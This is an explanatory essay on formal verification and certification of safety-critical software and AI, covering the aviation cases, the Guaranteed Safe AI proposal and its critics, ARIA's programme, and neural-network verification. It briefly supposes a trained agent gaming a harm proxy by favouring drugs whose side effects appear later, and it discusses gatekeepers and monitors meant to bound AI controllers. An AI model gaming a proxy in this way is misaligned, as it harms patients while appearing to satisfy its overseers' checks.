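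The tools depend on one another. Frama-C's proofs assume that the program has no invalid pointers or overflows, which Astrée checks. CompCert is a compiler proved to preserve the meaning of programs, provided that the source code has no undefined behaviour, and Astrée checks for this too. CompCert carries the results about the source code over to the object code, as DO-333 requires. Together, the tools provide evidence that is about as strong as this kind can be, but it concerns only whether the code meets its requirements.

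### Warsaw and the 737 MAX

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected wind shear and came in fast and slightly banked. According to the report of Poland's Main Commission of Aircraft Accident Investigation (1994), the right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft's logic did not allow the spoilers and thrust reversers to operate until the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more, because the wheels had not spun up on the wet surface. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

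The software did what its designers had specified. During those nine seconds, the aircraft was very nearly in the state described in the second row of the test table, with the right leg compressed, the left leg not compressed and the wheels slow. Level A testing would have included this case and recorded "not on the ground" as a pass, and a proof that the software met its specification would also have succeeded. The error was in the specification, which treated "both legs compressed or wheels fast" as equivalent to "on the ground", and nothing inside the software could expose it.

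The designers had good reason to be strict. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. But NASA's warning about requiring several conditions at once applies here, because the rule that protected against deployment in the air made deployment on the ground less reliable. The Polish commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the braking logic as a factor in the outcome, so calling Warsaw a software accident would be an exaggeration.

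The software played a much larger part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

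Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on the Lion Air crash, traced much of the problem to the hazard assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it. With that rating, Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. The committee found that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, and that reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements.

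A proof that MCAS moved the stabiliser whenever its reading was too high would have been valid on both flights. DO-333's requirement to justify assumptions might not have helped either, since Boeing had a justification that the industry accepted. One part of the software, the warning that the two sensors disagreed, did not meet its requirements. It did not work on most of the fleet because it had become tied to an optional display. Better verification could have caught that defect, but little in the committee's account suggests that this alone would have saved the aircraft.

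### Intent, correctness and innocuity

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, are considering organising the evidence around three Overarching Properties instead of DO-178C's long list of objectives. Michael Holloway of NASA defined these properties in 2019, and *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes them.

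Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Validation addresses intent, and verification addresses correctness. The foreseeable conditions serve as environment assumptions. Must-do and must-not-do requirements are both part of the defined behaviour, so correctness covers both once they are written down. Whether the list of requirements is right and complete is a question of intent.

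Innocuity serves as a general must-not-do requirement for anything the listed requirements leave out. If the cabinet's programmers left in a maintenance routine that opens every drawer, no requirement would mention it, so no requirements-based test would run it, and a proof that each requirement holds might not cover it. Structural coverage would reveal it as code the tests did not reach. But innocuity applies only to parts that no requirement needs. The A320's ground rule and MCAS's nose-down command were both in the specification, and both failed on intent. Formal methods contribute most to correctness, a good deal to innocuity and much less to intent, where they can find contradictions and gaps but not wrong assumptions about runways or pilots.

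### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

A neural network computes its output from numerical weights that a training program has adjusted to fit examples. The program that runs the network on the aircraft is ordinary code, mostly multiplication and addition. DO-178C applies to this code without difficulty, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes what certification loses when a neural network replaces ordinary code. Nobody writes down the network's detailed behaviour, because it emerges from training. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights, because they cannot tell what an individual weight does. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce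 100% coverage. The coverage figure is therefore uninformative for a network, whereas in ordinary code incomplete coverage warns engineers that something is untested or unwanted.

Paul and colleagues tried to build the whole argument anyway, for a hypothetical system that steers an airliner along the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a subsystem containing a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. The network is tiny by current standards, with an input of 128 pixels. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 flight simulator images, all of one runway.

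The hazard assessment and the high-level requirement were conventional. The assessment found that losing the steering and steering wrongly could both be catastrophic, which puts the system at level A. The high-level requirement is to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway when a filtered image arrives. In ordinary software, the low-level requirement would specify how to compute that angle. Here, it specifies that the training data must include every known non-adversarial variation that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Engineers can meet this requirement in full without knowing what the network learned. For example, the network's error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 on test images from the morning, the afternoon and overcast days, but 15.7 at night, even though about a quarter of the training images were night scenes.

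Innocuity was the hardest of the three properties, because nobody can identify a part of the network that no requirement needs. Paul and colleagues therefore broadened the question. Engineers must identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and mitigate each one, either in the component or downstream. They treat even ordinary misjudgments, on images of a kind the network was meant to handle, as failures. In their example of a downstream mitigation, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

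This safeguard is sensible but has an obvious gap. If darkness causes the three networks to make the same error, they will agree and the system will make no announcement. An announcement also helps little in the variant with no human pilot. The argument now depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove mathematically. Evidence that engineers used to get by inspecting the code now depends on foreseeing what could fail, which Boeing did not do adequately.

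Researchers have proved properties of some trained networks, including small ones for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Such a proof can support the claim that a network satisfies the stated property. It does not supply the missing low-level requirements, so an engineer cannot learn from it what else the network does.

### What regulators accept in late 2026

Regulators have so far mostly kept machine learning out of functions whose failure would cause the loss of the aircraft, though they have not ruled it out.

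The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants general rules in place before it approves many applications of AI. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that it may be difficult to describe an AI system's behaviour fully by breaking high-level requirements down into detailed ones, but insisted that AI must not lower safety expectations. Its approach, "learning assurance", moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. Applicants must show that their datasets represent the conditions of use, give measurable bounds on how well the model handles new inputs, and demonstrate that moving the model onto the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under guidance published in 2024, EASA would initially accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and none with machine-learning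 items at level A or B.

EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released further draft guidance (EASA, 2026) that extends to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. The draft explores such systems, but EASA is still a long way from permitting them to fly.

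The FAA started from individual applications. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", yet in its 2024 roadmap the FAA also tells applicants to use existing rules wherever they can. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals are for learned AI, which avoids the problem of self-modifying systems by not allowing changes in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the leading example, in which the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The case shows that a neural network can pass through the existing process, but at level D that process requires no structural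 coverage and comparatively little else.

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) states that AI differs from traditional software mainly in low-level requirements and their verification. It sees no general way to resolve these differences at present without "architectural mitigation", which in practice means designing the aircraft so that less depends on the AI. The notice recommends models that stay fixed in service, together with traditionally developed safety monitors that keep the whole system within bounds. Such a monitor has low-level requirements and traceable code, so engineers can apply all the methods in DO-178C and DO-333 to it. The notice also warns that testing an AI component in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and is no substitute for assurance during development.

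The nearest thing to a DO-178C for machine learning is a joint standard that SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation, gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The FAA has objected that the standard concentrates on the development process when the finished model is what should be evaluated, and EASA has worried that it will arrive too late to support the European rules. The first issue is meant to cover only fixed models trained by supervised learning, at levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

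## Can the required and forbidden behaviour of an AI system be stated precisely?

In autumn 2000, safety engineers on a University of York mailing list argued about how to assure "intelligent systems". Ken Frith opened the debate by asking how anyone could vouch for a system that keeps changing as it learns. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000), pointed to a more basic difficulty with the requirements, one that would remain even if the system never learned.

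In a formal design, some of the axioms state what the system has to do, so the method cannot prove that the required behaviour is right. In Harper's words, developers learn from formal methods "how to define a system, not what system to define". Engineers who already know that a specification is satisfactory can derive an error-free program from it, but verifying a program does not by itself show that its behaviour is acceptable.

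The argument is correct, and the Warsaw landing, which Harper also discusses, shows what it can mean in practice. But formal methods can still help engineers choose requirements, because one requirement can often be derived from another. For example, a hospital could derive the maximum dose of a drug from a limit on its concentration in the blood and a model of how the body absorbs it. The concentration limit is then the axiom, and pharmacologists may have better evidence for it than for a maximum dose. A proof tool can also help expose a bad requirement by deriving its consequences, for instance that three doctors can together order three times the maximum, though a person still has to recognise that the consequence is bad.

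Harper expected AI to make the problem worse. Engineers designing a collision-avoidance system can work out which behaviour is safe from a theory of how aircraft move, but nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence. Harper repeated the advice of several people in the debate that anyone who had to build such a system at once should remove the AI component, isolate it behind conventional interlocks, or withdraw from the project. The three-line dose check is an interlock of this kind. It also partly answers Frith, because the requirement "released ≤ max" does not refer to how the agent chooses a dose, so its meaning stays the same however much the agent has learned.

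### From a number to a judgement

Few requirements are as easy to state as that one. Here are three for the medicine cabinet, in order of difficulty.

The requirement "Release at most M milligrams" compares two numbers stored in the software. Once the hospital has chosen M, the formula and the English sentence mean nearly the same thing. The remaining gap is whether the drawer releases the amount specified by the software.

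"Give the drug only to the right patient" concerns a fact about the world, but the software checks it by comparing the patient number on the order with the number on a scanned wristband. This check matches the real requirement only if the wristband is on the right wrist and the person wearing it takes the tablet. A proof has to assume both conditions or use a model of how often they fail. If one wristband in 5,000 were wrong, a cabinet with a perfect check would still give about two of every 10,000 doses to the wrong person.

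Deciding whether a system meets the requirement "do no harm" takes a judgement as well as a model. Chemotherapy damages healthy tissue, but doctors give it because the alternative is usually worse. Whether it harms a particular patient depends on what would have happened without it, and on how the patient weighs a few more months of life against the side effects.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), shows how a requirement about harm might look in mathematical form. In simplified notation:

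```
P( for some person v:  Harmed(v) if the AI controller acts
                       and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing )  <  1/10,000
```

This formula is far more precise than "do no harm". It counts only harm that would not have happened if the controller had done nothing, and it limits the probability of that harm. But it does not define "Harmed", and defining it requires the judgement about chemotherapy. The limit also applies to one run of the model, so somebody has to choose how long a run lasts. If a run lasts a day, and days are independent, the formula allows about a 3.6% chance of harming someone over a year.

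Because the formula compares the agent's behaviour with doing nothing, a controller that never acts always passes, with a probability of harm of exactly zero. If the cabinet's agent ignores an emergency and the patient dies, the formula counts no harm unless the world model includes a nurse who would have stepped in if the agent had been switched off. The formula is therefore a must-not-do requirement, and the duty to answer urgent orders must be written separately. A runtime monitor also cannot check the formula directly, because it observes only what happened and not what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

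### Rules of the air and of the road

Regulators have already written down what pilots and drivers must and must not do, so their rules are an obvious source of specifications. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried this with Britain's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. They picked three rules that were clear and relevant to unmanned aircraft:

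- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

In temporal logic, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rules became roughly:

```
□ (objectApproaching → direction = right)
□ (changingHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬objectApproaching ∧ ¬toldOtherwise
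      → ¬(direction = right))
□ (taxiing → haveClearance)
```

Webster and colleagues then wrote a simple model of the aircraft's control system and analysed it with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible execution of a model. The model satisfied all three formulas.

Translating the rules into formulas is at least as informative as the result. The first two rules can conflict, because an aircraft near an aerodrome may meet another head-on. The second formula avoids the conflict with the condition "¬objectApproaching", which does not appear in the rule as quoted. The condition is sensible, but whoever wrote the formula had to decide which rule takes priority. A single variable for "told otherwise" covers the traffic pattern, ground signals and instructions from a controller. The first formula leaves out the condition that there is a danger of collision, so it requires a right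 turn whenever the software registers an approaching object.

That last variable is the most important simplification. In the model, "objectApproaching" stands for a fact about the world but records a message from the sensor unit. The model contains no sky or other aircraft, so the sensor unit sends its messages arbitrarily. The check therefore shows that the aircraft decides correctly given what its sensors report. Webster and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as one piece of evidence for certification. The A320's designers made a similar substitution when they used compressed landing gear and wheel speed to stand for "on the ground".

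Other rules were hard to translate. Some refer to likelihood or to another pilot's intention. Many have an unwritten exception, which pilots call airmanship, that they should follow the rule unless doing so would probably cause a serious problem. To express such exceptions, Webster and colleagues built a second control system, with 44 plans, in a language that represents an agent's beliefs and goals. A specification can then require the aircraft to turn right unless it believes that turning right is dangerous. But an aircraft with a false belief could meet that specification and still crash.

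Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, reviewed this work and similar attempts for road traffic. They judged that formalising all the Rules of the Air would not be feasible in practice, and that nobody could yet formalise requirements that refer to what a pilot of a given skill could do. AI has since made it easier to translate rules into formal language, but it does not settle what a rule should mean.

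Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, replaced traffic law's requirement of "reasonable care" with five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, and defined the minimum safe distances mathematically. Critics objected that the rules keep a car from being to blame for an accident, which is different from avoiding accidents. Another group formalised a German rule that an overtaking driver must not endanger anyone following in the next lane, and had to decide what "endangered" meant before they could prove anything. Both groups turned a judgement into numbers that a machine can check. This makes the judgement easier to inspect and criticise, but people still have to make it.

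### What a system must do after it breaks a rule

Laws also state what people must do when somebody has broken them. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines such duties in the EU's AI Act. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk AI systems comply with the law's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think a system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has violated the first.

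Deontic logic, the logic of obligation that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed using for robots, has an operator O for "it ought to be that". In the standard version, O(p) means that p is true in every ideal alternative to the actual world. "p is forbidden" is written O(¬p), and "p is permitted" means that p is not forbidden. O(p) can be true while p is false, so the logic can describe an obligation that has been broken. In temporal logic, by contrast, □p ("p always holds") is false of any run that violates p.

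The trouble starts when the logic has to represent both duties. Let c mean "the system complies" and r "the provider takes corrective action":

```
1.  O(c)          the system ought to comply
2.  ¬c → O(r)     if it does not comply, the provider ought to correct it
3.  O(c → ¬r)     it ought to be that nobody corrects a compliant system
4.  ¬c            the system does not comply
```

Lines 2 and 4 give O(r), so the provider ought to act. By line 1, the system complies in every ideal world, and by line 3 nobody corrects it in those worlds, which gives O(¬r), so the provider also ought not to act. Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts, so the four lines are inconsistent and any statement follows from them. A compliance checker built on them could derive any obligation for the provider, including an obligation to do serious harm.

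The usual remedy is dyadic deontic logic, in which an obligation can depend on a condition. O(r | ¬c) means, roughly, that r holds in the best of the worlds where the system does not comply. The formula does not constrain worlds where the system complies, so the conflict disappears. Lawniczak encoded the two duties this way in Isabelle, a proof assistant. The tools proved that a provider with a non-compliant system must inform the authorities, and found a counterexample to the claim that the provider must kill everyone. A reader suggested that line 3 should say the provider "need not" correct a compliant system, which would avoid the contradiction even in the standard logic.

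The cabinet needs duties of this kind because "Never release an overdose" gives no guidance once the agent has released one, although the next few minutes may decide whether the patient lives. The hospital can also require the agent to call a doctor within a minute of any overdose. It should then have the engineers prove that the agent meets this requirement without assuming that the first rule holds. Under that assumption overdoses never happen, so "after every overdose, the agent calls a doctor" is true even of an agent that cannot call anyone.

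Lawniczak also encoded part of Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, and the tools again reasoned correctly from the formulas. But the user has to supply yes-or-no answers to the difficult questions, such as whether a system uses a subliminal technique or causes psychological harm. One formula is also narrower than the law. The Act bans certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, but the formula covers only those with the objective. A system that distorted behaviour by accident could therefore break the law without violating the formula. The theorem prover could not detect this error because it takes the formula as an axiom.

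These experiments did not cover beliefs ("has reason to consider"), deadlines, exceptions, or matters of degree such as "strictly necessary", all of which the Act relies on. Duties that bind one party and not another were hard to represent in a form the tools could handle. The work shows that logicians can express the structure of obligations and bans, including what follows a breach, but it helps much less with the vague terms they contain.

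### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for AI specifications. Its authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal methods. They consider testing insufficient, especially when an adversary is looking for what the testers missed, and argue that dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

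Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This resembles Seshia and colleagues' scheme of a system S, an environment E and a property Φ, and Seshia co-wrote both. "Safety" here has its everyday meaning, so a specification may include must-do requirements. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

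Each component comes in levels, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | a trained black-box simulator | causal models that human experts have fully audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | a pool of human judges | hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | everything that people might want, in every context |
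| Verifier (0–10) | ad hoc tests | automated search for inputs that cause failures | a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The dose check arguably reaches the top level for its world model and its verifier, but only level 3 for its specification. Specifying "do no harm" would require level 6 or 7, and the world model would then have to include human bodies, which the verifier would have to reason about. A high level on one scale can therefore make high levels on the others harder to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough for high assurance.

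They acknowledge that harm is hard to specify because it is a vague predicate with controversial edge cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice proves harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The requirement could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could use a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the hospital defined harm as an abnormal pulse within an hour of the dose, an agent trained to avoid that might favour drugs whose side effects appear in the second hour.

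The worked examples vary widely in how precisely they state the required behaviour. For translating a program from C into Rust, the specification is that the two programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. Engineers can write that specification today. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. This restates the goal without making it much more precise.

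Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The guarantee is no better than the estimate of ε, which is empirical.

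Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less persuasive because the AI's predictions might come from a network that nobody can interpret, whereas the proposal needs a model that people can audit. They themselves note that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when modelling human behaviour.

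### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson have criticised the proposal especially strongly. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs, gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson has written a long critique of formal verification for AI safety. Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, have replied to objections like theirs.

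Hatfield-Dodds first objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proposal does not call for proofs about large models. The verifier would check what such a model produces, and any networks inside the proof would be small. This answers the objection for systems like the cabinet, where the model's output is checked before it affects the world. It answers the objection less fully for ARIA's original plan, in which developers would train an autonomous controller for verifiability and prove limits on its behaviour, because the size of the controller matters there.

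The critics' main objection is that somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds says of the three components that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its landing software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely.

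Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Proofs based on a model are valid if it allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. A runtime monitor can switch to a cautious backup if something happens that the model does not allow for. This is a good answer where engineers know a reliable bound. If the drawer holds only twenty tablets, no error by the agent can release more. Where engineers know no useful bound, a model cautious enough to cover every possibility makes every proof fail. If the model assumes that any patient might be allergic to any drug, the cabinet could not release anything.

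Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. That is valuable, but it does not show that the assumptions are correct. It also does not fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, who would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

Omohundro answers that engineers build reliable bridges from models whose limits they know, and that a proof tool could confirm that a design follows their rules. Another participant in that exchange replied that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy them all. This objection is serious because the proposal is meant mainly to protect against adversaries. Omohundro accepts that current engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and wants formal models of their attacks too, which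 would require writing more specifications.

The sharpest disagreement is over machines that synthesise DNA. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed requiring proof that what these machines make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson noted that in 2022 researchers at the forefront of the field simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

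Ammann replies that nobody needs to simulate a body, because it would be enough to check each protein that a virus can make against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject any virus that might get in. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is too hard for now. The proposal shows how a cautious substitute for "harmless" could make the problem much smaller, though "cannot enter a human cell" is still a narrower requirement.

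Omohundro gives a simpler reply, in which the machine would refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority that has approved it. This works because the machine has to check only data that it holds. But Omohundro also concedes the critics' point about biology, since the proof would show that somebody had approved the sequence, and a committee would still have to judge whether it was safe.

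The two sides hardly disagree about language. Dickson observes that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so no one can say precisely what would count as misinformation. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, and recommends it for domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. This concession makes the proposal more credible but much narrower. Hatfield-Dodds has complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. The complaint is fair, although it applies to the advocates as a group more than to any one of them. Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both want formal methods used alongside other safety work, and differ mainly over how large a share of the effort formal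 methods deserve.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began work in mid-2024 as a practical test of these ideas. In Dalrymple's original plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers. A "gatekeeper" would let these controllers act only within proven limits. One of the plan's stated aims was to refute the claim that nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. A larger aim was international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

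The programme has since dropped part of this plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had intended to award £18 million to a non-profit body to develop the machine learning, and had paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway.

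This also bears on Dickson's objection that AI would not help enough until it was too late. Ammann and Omohundro correctly predicted rapid progress in AI theorem proving. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, and thought the difficulty lay in models and specifications. Under the programme's own plans, much of the remaining work is now in those two areas.

In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because of faster AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now goes to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids,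 water systems and air traffic control, which are increasingly connected over the internet.

The change moves the programme's first tests to requirements that are relatively easy to state. A firewall handles data, and "no unauthorised message gets through" is much closer to "dose at most M" than to "do no harm". The change does not prove the critics right, because neither reason for it was that the specification problem had defeated the original plan. The thesis keeps physical systems such as energy and transport networks as later goals, along with limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists how quickly it can move beyond cybersecurity as an open question.

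Ammann also accepts something close to Harper's argument. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to check these carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people state what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions in what they have written. It is also funding research on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. Someone has to choose a figure such as one in 10,000, and the people who write the formula may not be those who bear the risk.

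Ammann suggests that for scientific models of the climate or of epidemics, where even the causes are uncertain, verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A proof would then show that the parts of a climate model do not contradict one another, but scientists would still have to find out whether the model is right about the climate.

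## What has been proved about trained neural networks?

A trained network is a long formula whose numbers no longer change, so people can prove theorems about it, as they can about the dose check. Nearly all of these theorems have the same form. An engineer describes a region of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region gives a permitted output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write this as:

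```
for all x:  P(x) → Q(f(x))
```

Here f is the network, P describes the input region and Q describes the permitted outputs, so P is a precondition and Q a postcondition, as in Hoare's method. The verifier searches for a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. These networks always finish after a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem does not arise, but verification is still difficult because there are so many cases to check.

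### A network with two hidden units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. This network has two of them:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and that the engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is to pass a range for each quantity through the network, layer by layer. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it does not prove the property. The ranges do not record that h1 and h2 cannot both be positive, just as a range for "ordered" could not show that "ordered minus ordered" is zero.

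The verifier can recover this fact by splitting the problem into two cases:

1. If x1 ≥ x2, then x2 − x1 is at most 0, so h2 is 0. That leaves y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
2. If x1 < x2, then h1 is 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

A constraint solver checks the same requirement by searching for a violation. In the first case, it checks whether any x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 satisfy x1 ≥ x2 and x1 − x2 > 1.5. Because the case fixes whether each ReLU is active or inactive, all the constraints are linear, and standard algorithms can show that they have no solution. If the engineer had required y ≤ 0.9, the solver could have returned the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

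The best current verifiers put off splitting by passing formulas through the network instead of ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Therefore:

```
h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2
```

When the verifier adds these, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1, without splitting on any units. In larger networks the inputs usually don't cancel completely, so the verifier splits on some units and computes the bounds again.

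Splitting on every unit is infeasible for all but tiny networks, since 300 ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so verifiers will probably take extremely long on some instances. Their solver, Reluplex, temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input and repairs the mismatch as it searches. It splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to resolve the mismatch. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve all the others.

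### The collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex became known for its results on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. ACAS Xu's developers first computed the advice by optimising a mathematical model of encounters and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That was a lot of memory for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

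Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier assurance work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

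Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| | Property, abridged | Networks | Result | Hours, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all hold | 8 |
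| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all hold | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
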